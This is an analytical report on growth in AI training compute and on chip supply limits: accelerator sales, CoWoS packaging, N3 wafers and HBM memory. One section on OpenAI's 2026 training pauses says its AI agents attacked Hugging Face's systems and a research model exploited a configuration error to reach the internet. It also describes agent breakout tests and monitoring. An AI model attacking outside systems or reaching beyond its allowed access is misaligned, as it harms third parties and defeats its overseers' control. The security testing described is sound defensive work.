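Even so, a developer may not want to move compute from experiments to its biggest run. Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, has argued that developers need experiments to check their algorithms before they commit to a long, expensive run.

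### Larger clusters and longer runs

Over the longer term, most of the growth in training compute has come from larger clusters of better chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5× a year. The length of training runs grew about 1.4× a year, according to Epoch AI. Together, these account for growth of about 3.5× a year. If training compute grew 5× a year, a factor of about 1.4 remains unexplained.

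Higher utilisation, lower-precision arithmetic and training on more than one cluster could each account for part of the unexplained growth. It could also be smaller than it looks, because the studies cover different sets of systems and models. The unexplained factor is only 1.14 if training compute grew 4× a year, but 1.7 if it grew 6×.

The contribution of longer training runs is also uncertain. Epoch AI attributes about a third of compute growth since 2018 to them, but if run length grows 1.4× a year and compute grows 5× a year, longer runs account for only about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The two figures cover different periods, and the 1.4× rate is based on only 38 models.

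Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer that starts later can use better algorithms and cheaper chips. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and that chips deliver 1.35× as much performance per dollar each year. Waiting a year therefore makes the same budget about 4.05 times as effective. For a run that must end on a fixed date, the best length is

1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

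If algorithms improve only 2× a year, the best length for a training run rises to about 12 months. At 6× a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, it falls below 6 months. Epoch AI's full calculation gives a 90% interval of 6 to 14 months. On the current trend, run lengths would reach the central estimate in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The calculation leaves out growth in the developer's budget because it assumes engineers can add new chips during a run. If they can't, developers have a stronger reason to wait for a larger cluster, and the best run length is shorter. Once runs stop lengthening, training compute grows about 3.6× a year instead of 5×, unless another factor grows faster.

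### Larger sites and runs across several sites

Computing power at the largest single sites has recently grown faster than supercomputer performance did over the longer record. Epoch AI finds that it grows 3.3× a year at the largest site. If training runs also lengthen by 1.4× a year, training compute at a single site could grow 4.6× a year.

| Date | Largest known site | Computing power (H100e) |
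|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million |
| January 2028 (expected) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

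The last two rows imply slower growth, about 2.2× a year. A larger site could still appear before 2028, but because sites take two years to build, most of the ones opening in 2027 are probably already known.

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. Together, those runs would use about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly enough to repeat Grok 4's training. If the largest training run had grown 5× a year from Grok 4, the largest run in December 2025 would have been about twice the size of Grok 4's and would have taken the site two months.

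Lee expected Microsoft's site in Wisconsin to handle over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. In Epoch AI's later data, a campus in Cedar Rapids is projected to reach roughly the same capacity, 3.5 million H100e, in November 2027. By then, a run on the 5× trend would use about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP and take around six months at a site of that size. Developers could stay on the trend at one site until the end of 2027, but only by tripling the length of the run.

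Developers could also train across several sites. Epoch AI's figures for mid-2026 put Fairwater Atlanta at 740,000 H100 equivalents and four other sites that serve OpenAI at about 1.3 million combined. If OpenAI could use all five for one run, it would have 2.8 times as much computing power as at Atlanta alone. Microsoft shares three of the five sites, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

Joining sites also reduces efficiency, because the chips have to exchange results over longer distances. It raises the maximum size of a run, but after that the maximum grows only as fast as the developer's total compute.

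### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

Developers sometimes delay large runs for reasons unrelated to chips. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was holding back its largest planned RL run.

OpenAI gave safety reasons for both decisions. Its AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its upcoming Astra model showed signs of critical hacking ability. OpenAI wanted to secure its research systems, expand monitoring and run smaller tests of the models' behaviour before continuing. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

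A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

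The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. A delay of that length lowers a trend of 5× per year by about 10% at any given date, which is far less than the uncertainty in the estimates. A longer pause on the largest runs would have a bigger effect, and outsiders could mistake it for a shortage of accelerators.

The new safeguards also use compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, including inference during RL training with tools. If that overhead persists, part of each developer's growing compute supply will go to monitoring models rather than training them.

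## How fast accelerator output has grown

Epoch AI estimates that accelerator designers sold about 43 times as much computing power in the third quarter of 2025 as in the last quarter of 2022. Most designers don't publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI works out the quantities from financial reports, company statements and analysts' figures. Any error in its method carries over into the growth rates.

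### From revenue to computing power

The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable. For each type of chip, the calculation is

computing power sold = compute revenue × the chip's share of revenue ÷ average price × speed relative to an H100

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI removes 1% to 5% for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip types, mainly using what executives said on earnings calls. If B200s brought in $10 billion at $37,000 each, Nvidia sold about 270,000 of them. Each B200 counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), for a total of about 680,000 H100e.

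Price is a large source of error. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100 at $22,000 to $30,000, and the lower price implies 36% more chips than the higher one. Some of Nvidia's revenue comes from complete servers, which makes its revenue per chip higher than the price of the chip alone. The split between chip types is uncertain too, because Nvidia doesn't give a consistent breakdown.

In late 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that through October the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Measured in H100 equivalents, the model's total is only about 7% below Huang's because the two errors partly cancel. But the model overcounts the older chips and undercounts the newer ones, so it probably understates growth in 2025.

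The other designers disclose less. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google, then divides that by a chip price calculated from component costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates of volume. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon, where large data centres full of Trainium chips establish a firm minimum but there is little evidence of the total.

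Most of the 90% intervals extend by about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The database also leaves out some chips, including those Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. These omissions affect the estimated level of output more than its estimated growth, as long as the missing share stays about the same.

### The record since 2022

The table is based on quarterly figures Epoch AI published in January 2026. Each growth rate compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

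| Quarter | Computing power sold (million H100e) | Growth, all tracked designers | Growth, Nvidia and Google only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 0.09 | | |
| Q4 2023 | 0.53 | 5.9× | 5.9× |
| Q2 2024 | 1.12 | 4.6× | 3.4× |
| Q4 2024 | 1.90 | 3.6× | 2.9× |
| Q2 2025 | 3.05 | 2.7× | 3.1× |
| Q3 2025 | 3.89 | 2.9× | 3.1× |

The two growth columns differ because the database covers AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. In Epoch AI's table, these designers supplied 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year. Adding them immediately raised the total by a third, which makes growth in 2024 look faster than it was. Epoch AI expected the missing earlier data to make little difference, reasoning that these designers made less than 10% of AI chips in early 2024.

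### Why the published growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI computing power, which measure different things over different periods.

| Growth per year | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | Nvidia computing power installed in data centres | 2019 to 2024 |
| 3.3× | Computing power sold each quarter, all tracked designers | 2022 to 2025 |
| about 6× | Computing power sold each quarter | 2023 |
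| about 2.5× | Computing power sold each quarter | 2024 to 2026 |

The 2.3× rate is for the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use, not annual sales. Epoch AI estimated this total by adding up Nvidia's sales, assuming that chips start work three months after the sale and last five years on average. The total grew only 1.9× in the year to the first quarter of 2024, because the new H100s joined a large number of A100s already in use. It grew about 2.75× in the year to the end of 2024.

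This rate stays at 2.3× or 2.4× a year with installation delays of one to six months and average lifetimes of three to nine years. The 2024 total includes Hopper chips with a combined speed of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 3 million H100s. This is close to the newer sales database's figure of 2.9 million for Nvidia's sales through September 2024. Both figures are based on Nvidia's revenue, so comparing them can't reveal an error in how much of it came from AI chips.

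Epoch AI describes the rate of 3.3× a year (90% interval 2.7× to 4.1×) as growth in total available capacity, but it fitted that rate to quarterly sales. The central estimate may be a little low, because the last quarter in the data included less than a month of Nvidia's sales. A simple fit to the published table gives 3.4× a year with the incomplete quarters at either end and 3.9× without them.

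The 2.5× rate is lower mainly because it starts after the surge of 2023, when Nvidia rapidly increased H100 production following the release of ChatGPT. One year of 6× growth followed by two years of 2.5× growth averages 3.3× a year:

(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3

The January table already showed growth of 2.6× a year between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, so the lower figure doesn't mean that sales weakened in 2026. A forecast should use the rate since 2024, because the earlier rate includes a jump from a very small base.

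### Whether growth has slowed since 2024

The further slowdown in Epoch AI's October 2026 data isn't statistically significant, because only about ten quarters of data were available and sales grow unevenly. In the January table, sales rose 43% in the first quarter of 2025 and 12% in the second. Growth of 2.5× a year averages 26% a quarter and growth of 2× averages 19%, a seven-point difference that is hard to detect when the quarterly rate can change by about 30 points from one quarter to the next.

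Much of the unevenness arises because sales of computing power jump when a faster chip replaces an older one, then grow more slowly until the next replacement. Epoch AI's October data included no revenue from Nvidia's Rubin chips because the company hadn't recorded any by the end of its July quarter. The latest figures therefore came from late in the Blackwell generation, when growth would be slow even if the long-run trend had not changed.

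### More spending and better chips

Output can grow because buyers spend more or because each dollar buys more computing power:

growth in output = growth in spending on chips × growth in performance per dollar

Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by dividing the combined performance of all chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose 49% a year adjusted for inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, or 45% a year without that adjustment. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

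Capital expenditure is a rough measure of spending. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* covers the hyperscalers, the five companies that run the largest data-centre fleets: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their capital expenditure has grown 70% a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023 and reached nearly $500 billion in 2025. Because the companies define capital expenditure differently, Epoch AI calculated it from their filings as cash spending plus new finance leases.

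Multiplying the two rates gives 1.70 × 1.45 ≈ 2.5× a year, which matches the growth in computing power sold since 2024. The match is partly luck, because capital expenditure also pays for land, buildings and power equipment, and hyperscalers aren't the only buyers of chips. Actual spending on chips, in 2025 dollars, roughly tripled from about $39 billion in 2023 to $120 billion in 2024, then grew by only about 60% to $196 billion in 2025.

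The performance-per-dollar series and the sales data also measure performance differently. The performance-per-dollar series uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. Epoch AI's figures imply that a B300, the later version of Blackwell, counts as nearly four H100s in this series, probably because of its speed with 4-bit numbers. In the sales data, which use 8-bit speeds, it counts as 2.53 H100s. At Epoch AI's prices, a B300 provides about 14% less 8-bit computing power per dollar than a B200.

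The next table counts the B300 at its 8-bit speed, so both factors use the same unit as the sales data.

| Change | Spending on chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.63× | 1.67× | 2.7× |

The 2025 result is close to the 2.8× growth that the January sales table shows for the first three quarters. This is only a consistency check, because Epoch AI derives spending from its own estimates of units sold. The first row somewhat overstates growth because coverage widened in 2024.

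Growth came mostly from higher spending in 2024, but about half of it came from better chips in 2025. If performance per dollar had stayed flat in 2025, output would have grown only about 1.6×. Growth of 2.5× a year therefore depends on designers continuing to make much better chips, as well as on buyers' budgets.

Average performance per dollar rose partly because buyers chose different chips. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 more than four times as much. Epoch AI prices the Google and Amazon chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is much closer to the cost of production than Nvidia's prices are. A shift towards these chips raises the average even if no chip improves. The average also rose when Nvidia stopped selling the H20, a weak chip it made for China. Without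 the H20, performance per dollar in the first quarter of 2025 would have been about 9% higher.

### Output by designer

| Designer | First three quarters of 2024 (million H100e) | First three quarters of 2025 (million H100e) | Growth | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.09 | 5.97 | 2.9× | 62% |
| Google | 0.45 | 1.86 | 4.2× | 19% |
| Amazon | 0.40 | 0.96 | 2.4× | 10% |
| AMD | 0.34 | 0.47 | 1.4× | 5% |
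| Huawei | 0.14 | 0.40 | 2.9× | 4% |
| Total | 3.41 | 9.66 | 2.8× | |

Nvidia's share of the market stayed about the same as the market grew much larger, while Google's share rose and AMD's fell. Nvidia received about 80% of the money spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. Its share of spending is higher than its share of computing power because its customers pay its full profit margin.

Google's output accelerated again in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e), because a larger share were powerful new chips. The average TPU rose from about 2.1 H100e to 2.5.

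Over a full year, by contrast, the number of TPUs Google bought barely changed while their computing power grew 2.5×, if Epoch AI's January estimate for the third quarter of 2025 still holds. That estimate was about 780,000 TPUs with 0.8 million H100e of computing power. Most of the gain in computing power came from higher spending, since a TPUv7 has about 2.5 times the computing power of a TPU v6e but costs about three times as much.

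### The latest results

NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Rubin systems brought in nearly $20 billion of this in their first quarter of production shipments, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware).

Revenue grew 2.1×, so Nvidia's output kept up with the 2.5× trend only if its products provided more computing power per dollar than a year earlier. If its other data-centre products provided the same amount per dollar as before, Rubin would need to provide about twice as much for total output to have grown 2.5×. The B200 provided about 1.8 times as much per dollar as the H100, and a similar gain for Rubin would put Nvidia's output growth at 2.4×. The first Rubin sales are therefore consistent with the trend since 2024, but they don't suggest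 another surge like that of 2023.

Nvidia said that its hyperscale partners brought Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. This may shorten the delay between sales and operating compute, at least for the largest buyers.

The same results show that hyperscalers' capital expenditure has become a less useful guide to chip spending, because much of the growth in 2026 came from other customers. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew 71% to $60.1 billion, in line with the trend in their capital expenditure. Sales to everyone else, including smaller AI cloud companies, almost tripled to $47.5 billion. The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from about 69% to 56% in a year.

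Broadcom has been growing faster than Nvidia. Its AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, up 221% from a year earlier, and it forecast $21.7 billion for the fourth, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. This revenue also includes networking products, as well as chips for customers other than Google, such as OpenAI, whose first chip Broadcom has begun to ship.

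### Spending plans for 2027

Capital expenditure stayed on trend in early 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the five hyperscalers spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter, very close to Epoch AI's projection of $155.1 billion. If the trend continues, they would spend $770 billion in 2026, which would require an average of about $205 billion in each remaining quarter, and more than $1 trillion in 2027. After the first-quarter results, Fortune's *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026) put the companies' own plans for 2026 somewhat lower, at about $700 billion.

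Chip designers expect strong growth in 2027, but Broadcom's forecast implies a slowdown from its current pace. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said its AI business could double in 2027, after revenue more than tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Broadcom already has customers for some of this growth. According to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Broadcom has a contract to deploy 1.3 GW of chips for OpenAI in 2027 and will begin delivering a 1 GW order to Meta in the second half of that year. Anthropic is due to gain access to another 5 GW of TPUs, starting in 2027. Nvidia has raised its forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 and greatly increased its purchase commitments to suppliers.

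Longer-term forecasts assume much slower growth in spending. investingLive's *AI infrastructure spend on track to rival world's largest economies, Goldman says* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects four hyperscalers to spend more than $5 trillion through the end of the decade. Assuming they spend $700 billion in 2026, their spending would grow about 18% a year if the $5 trillion covers 2026 to 2030, or about 25% a year if it covers only 2027 to 2030.

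With performance per dollar improving 45% a year, spending growth of 18% to 25% would increase the computing power hyperscalers buy by 1.7× to 1.8× a year. The total computing power sold could grow faster if other buyers' spending keeps growing faster than the hyperscalers' spending, as it did in 2026. But for that total to grow 2.5× a year until 2030, overall spending on chips would have to keep rising by about 70% a year, far faster than Goldman Sachs expects for the hyperscalers.

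## Which component limits accelerator output

The scarcest of three components (logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging) limits how many accelerators designers can sell. Packaging was the main limit from 2023 to early 2025, and memory replaced it later in 2025. In 2026 most of the leading accelerators began moving to TSMC's N3 process, which made logic wafers scarce as well. By late 2026 all three components were in short supply.

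### From packaging to memory

Epoch AI first estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* revises these shares to 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic.

Epoch AI starts with the number of chips each designer sold, adds chips and parts that the designers had made but not sold, and works out how many logic wafers, packaging wafers and gigabytes of memory they required. It then divides these totals by its estimates of world supply. To estimate logic supply, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by the price of a wafer, then scales up the result to include other manufacturers. For packaging, it uses analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity. It measures HBM in dollars, using the memory makers' own figures for the size of the market, which grew from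 $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI shortened its lag for logic wafers from 16 weeks to ten. Because supply is growing quickly, the shorter lag compares the same chips with a later, larger supply of wafers, which probably explains part of the fall from 12% to 10%.

The quarterly estimates show when the limit moved.

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Their share of HBM |
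|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in 2025, while demand for memory grew even faster. The four designers' spending on HBM rose from $12.1 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025, mainly because Nvidia's new chips carry much more of it. Memory rose from 52% to 63% of accelerator component costs in two years, according to Epoch AI, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%.

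The annual shares are more reliable than the quarterly ones, which depend heavily on when Epoch AI assumes the designers used each part. Epoch AI says the shares for CoWoS in the first quarter of 2025 and HBM in the last quarter are especially sensitive to this assumption. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so the packaging shares also depend on analysts' estimates. If the true capacity for 2025 was 10% higher than analysts thought, the four designers used 79% of it rather than 87%. JP Morgan's estimate that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024 is close to Epoch AI's 187,000, though the two disagree more about Google.

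A high share also doesn't prove that a component was scarce. Manufacturers make HBM and CoWoS packages almost entirely for AI chips, so AI designers would use most of the supply even if there were plenty. The suppliers' statements that they had sold out are stronger evidence of scarcity. Similarly, a 10% share of logic didn't mean that TSMC had idle lines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a softer limit because AI designers could outbid phone and PC makers for wafers instead of waiting for new factories.

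### Packaging capacity

Epoch AI takes its capacity figures from the trade publications SemiWiki and DigiTimes and the research firm TrendForce. TrendForce's higher forecast for 2026 appears in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth at the midpoint | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | | SemiWiki |
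| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× | SemiWiki |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× | SemiWiki, TrendForce |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4× | SemiWiki, DigiTimes |
| 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–130,000 | 1.8× | TrendForce |

Sales depend on capacity over the whole year. If capacity rises steadily between the year-end figures, TSMC can package 1.6 to 1.8 times as many wafers in 2026 as in 2025. For sales of computing power to grow 2.5×, each packaging wafer must carry 1.4 to 1.6 times as much computing power, or other companies must do more of the packaging.

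The number of packages per wafer is falling because designers are putting more dies and memory into each one. TSMC measures a package's interposer in multiples of the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. It now makes interposers 5.5 times that limit, with a yield above 98%, and plans one 14 times that limit for 2028, which will hold up to 20 HBM stacks, according to 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. By area alone, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for fewer than 15 of the current interposers and fewer than 6 of the planned ones. Each larger package contains more computing power, which helps make up for the lower number, but large rectangles waste more space at the edge of a round wafer.

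Customers can get some of this packaging done by companies other than TSMC. ASE (including its subsidiary SPIL) and Amkor, which package chips for other companies, have taken orders that TSMC couldn't fill. Nvidia used Amkor to package H200s intended for China. Intel offers a different method, EMIB, which connects dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of a large interposer. Google and Amazon have begun to adopt it for TPU and Trainium chips. These sources don't include figures for how much capacity the alternatives add.

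Analysts and TSMC describe the packaging shortage differently. In March 2026, Chiam, Xie and Wang judged in SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026) that it was easing and that wafers had become the main limit. They argued that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer supply can fill. But in July, TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said packaging was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He welcomed Intel's competition because it would help TSMC sell more wafers, which implies that packaging was limiting at least some of those sales. In October he said that TSMC still couldn't fully meet demand for CoWoS, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026).

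Both accounts can be right, because the scarcest component differs between chip designers. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that Nvidia reserved wafers, packaging and memory early, while Google was slower to secure some critical parts and couldn't expand as fast as it wanted.

### Why N3 wafers became scarce

Most accelerators sold in 2025 used TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes. Nvidia's Rubin and its companion processor Vera, Google's TPUv7, Amazon's Trainium3 and parts of AMD's MI400 use N3.

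According to Epoch AI's figures, the four designers used about 380,000 wafers in 2025, or 10% of the 3.8 million made on the 5-nanometre and N3 processes combined. Making all those chips on N3 would have raised their share to 27%, because world output of N3 alone was about 1.4 million wafers. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Growth in chip sales and the addition of processors and networking chips explain most of the rest of the 2026 increase.

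Phones and PCs were using N3 before accelerators did. Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers combined, according to Epoch AI. Phone makers will eventually move to TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process (N2), but many of their current products still depend on N3.

TSMC was slow to prepare for this. Chiam and colleagues point out that the AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's annual capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. TSMC also had a policy of not adding capacity to a process once capacity had reached the planned level. In April 2026, Wei announced that the company would make an exception for N3 because of demand from AI (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

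N3 output has nevertheless grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 710,000 N3 wafers in 2024 and 1.28 million in 2025. SemiAnalysis's figure for 2025 is 1.19 million. In the third quarter of 2026, N3 brought in 33% of wafer revenue, up from 25% in the first quarter. TSMC's total revenue in the third quarter was $46.7 billion, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If wafers accounted for 85% of that, as they did in late 2025, N3 revenue was about $13 billion, roughly double that of a year earlier. Higher prices may account for some of the increase, but TSMC must also have made many more wafers.

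### Moving wafers from phones to accelerators

Until new factories open, AI chip designers can get more N3 wafers mainly by taking them from other customers. Chiam and colleagues calculate what would happen if TSMC moved some of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to accelerators.

| Share of smartphone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | or extra TPUv7s |
|---|---|---|---|
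| 5% | 22,000 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,000 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million |

The 1.5 million TPUv7s would add about 3.5 million H100e, or 11% of 2026 sales if sales grow 2.5×. Moving 5% of the wafers would add only about 2%.

The larger case implies that one wafer supplies six or seven Rubin GPUs. A wafer that yields 41 good dies, as in the earlier example, should supply about 20 GPUs at two dies each. The other N3 chips in a Rubin system probably explain the difference, as with Dylan Patel's wafer count. At six or seven GPUs per wafer, his 55,000 wafers per gigawatt would supply about 350,000 Rubin GPUs.

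Weak phone sales may make such a transfer easier. Rising memory prices have made phones more expensive. Phone makers had planned for slight growth in shipments in 2026, but in March Chiam and colleagues saw signs that shipments would fall by more than 10%. But extra logic dies are useful only if designers can also get memory and packaging for them.

This source of growth will soon run out. Raising AI's share of TSMC's N3 wafers from 60% to 86% gives accelerators and related chips 1.43 times as many wafers, even if total output stays the same. Raising it from 86% to 100% would multiply that supply by only another 1.16 and leave no N3 wafers for other chips.

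### Cleanrooms and new factories

Chipmaking machines must be kept in a cleanroom, a large hall with filtered air and tightly controlled temperature and vibration, because a speck of dust can ruin a die. A company that has filled its cleanrooms can't add machines until it finishes another building. Chiam and colleagues expected the lack of cleanroom space to keep TSMC from meeting N3 demand for two years from March 2026.

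In the meantime, TSMC is increasing N3 output from its existing factories by converting 5-nanometre machines to N3 and doing some of the work on N3 wafers in other factories. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 lines to run above 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. These measures have limits. For example, converting a 5-nanometre line removes capacity for making Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were still expected to outsell Rubin in 2026.

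TSMC has announced four additional N3 factories.

| Factory | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (second factory) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan (a further factory) | First half of 2028 |
| Japan (second factory) | 2028 |

A new factory takes time to reach full output, and a finished wafer takes about ten more weeks to become an accelerator ready for sale. The first Tainan factory will therefore add little to chip sales before late 2027, and the other three will add to sales mostly from 2028.

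N2 will help too, because some accelerators will use it and every phone chip that moves to it frees N3 wafers. TSMC began volume production of N2 in late 2025, and the process accounted for 8% of wafer revenue by the third quarter of 2026. TSMC expects N2 capacity to more than double in 2027.

TSMC raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July. It plans to spend 70% to 80% of this on advanced processes and 10% to 20% on packaging, testing, photomasks and other items. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so it needs to spend at least $19 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of its range. The most it has spent in a quarter so far in 2026 is $15.7 billion.

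Analysts expect TSMC to spend about $75 billion in 2027, while Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. TSMC is building and equipping around 20 factories at once, instead of the usual four or five. But Wei said in July that higher equipment prices were one reason for the larger 2026 budget, so capacity won't grow as much as spending.

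TSMC remains wary of building too much. Wei said he believes each customer's forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans aggressively. TSMC therefore checks whether data centres are being built, to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. This caution protects TSMC if demand collapses, but it will prolong the shortage if the customers' forecasts are right.

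### Why memory is hard to expand

HBM is a type of DRAM, the memory used in phones, PCs and servers. The same companies make HBM and ordinary DRAM, often with the same machines. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a gigabit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses.

HBM uses more silicon partly because its vertical connections and wide data interface take up space that could otherwise hold memory cells. Manufacturers also lose more chips, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack and designers are moving from 8 layers to 12. If each layer had a 99% chance of being good, 92% of 8-layer stacks would work but only 89% of 12-layer stacks. Nvidia's demand for very fast HBM4 increases these losses, because fewer chips reach the required speed.

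The amount of HBM per accelerator has grown along with computing power.

| Accelerator | HBM (gigabytes) | Gigabytes per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 80 |
| H200 | 141 | 141 |
| B200 | 192 | 76 |
| B300 | 288 | 114 |

Rubin has about as much HBM as the B300. If 350,000 Rubins fill a gigawatt and provide 1.6 to 2.1 million H100e, as Patel's prices suggest, each one has about 5 H100e of computing power. That would be about half as much memory per H100e as a B300 has, so a designer switching from the B300 to Rubin could sell about twice as much computing power with the same supply of HBM. The gain may be brief, because Rubin Ultra, the next version, is due to carry about four times as much HBM as Rubin.

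AI already uses a large share of the world's memory production. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of phones and other consumer devices would free nearly 28 billion gigabits of DRAM, equal to 7% of total DRAM demand and almost 80% of HBM demand. HBM therefore accounts for about 9% of DRAM demand in gigabits. Because it needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per gigabit as other DRAM, it uses 22% to 28% of DRAM wafers.

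The 80% figure overstates how easily memory makers could switch from phones to AI. If they used the freed wafers for HBM, they would get only a quarter to a third as many gigabits, which would raise HBM supply by 20% to 27%. Chiam and colleagues consider a 10% to 15% fall in consumer shipments more likely and think memory makers have already planned for it.

AI servers also need ordinary DRAM. Each Vera processor in a Rubin system comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor. Moving too many wafers to HBM would therefore leave the same data centres short of ordinary DRAM.

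Rising DRAM prices have made the problem worse by weakening manufacturers' incentive to switch to HBM. HBM used to be much more profitable than ordinary DRAM, but by early 2026 the general memory shortage had raised profit margins on ordinary DRAM to about the same level or higher. AI companies may have to pay more for HBM in 2027, but they can afford to. In 2025, doubling the price of HBM would have added only about 16% to what buyers spent on AI chips.

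### What the memory makers expect

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had effectively sold all their HBM by May 2026, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines for them. According to Tom's Hardware, Micron has said the shortage could last beyond 2026 and that it can supply only about half to two-thirds of what key customers want. Customers may be inflating their orders to get a larger allocation, so the true gap could be smaller.

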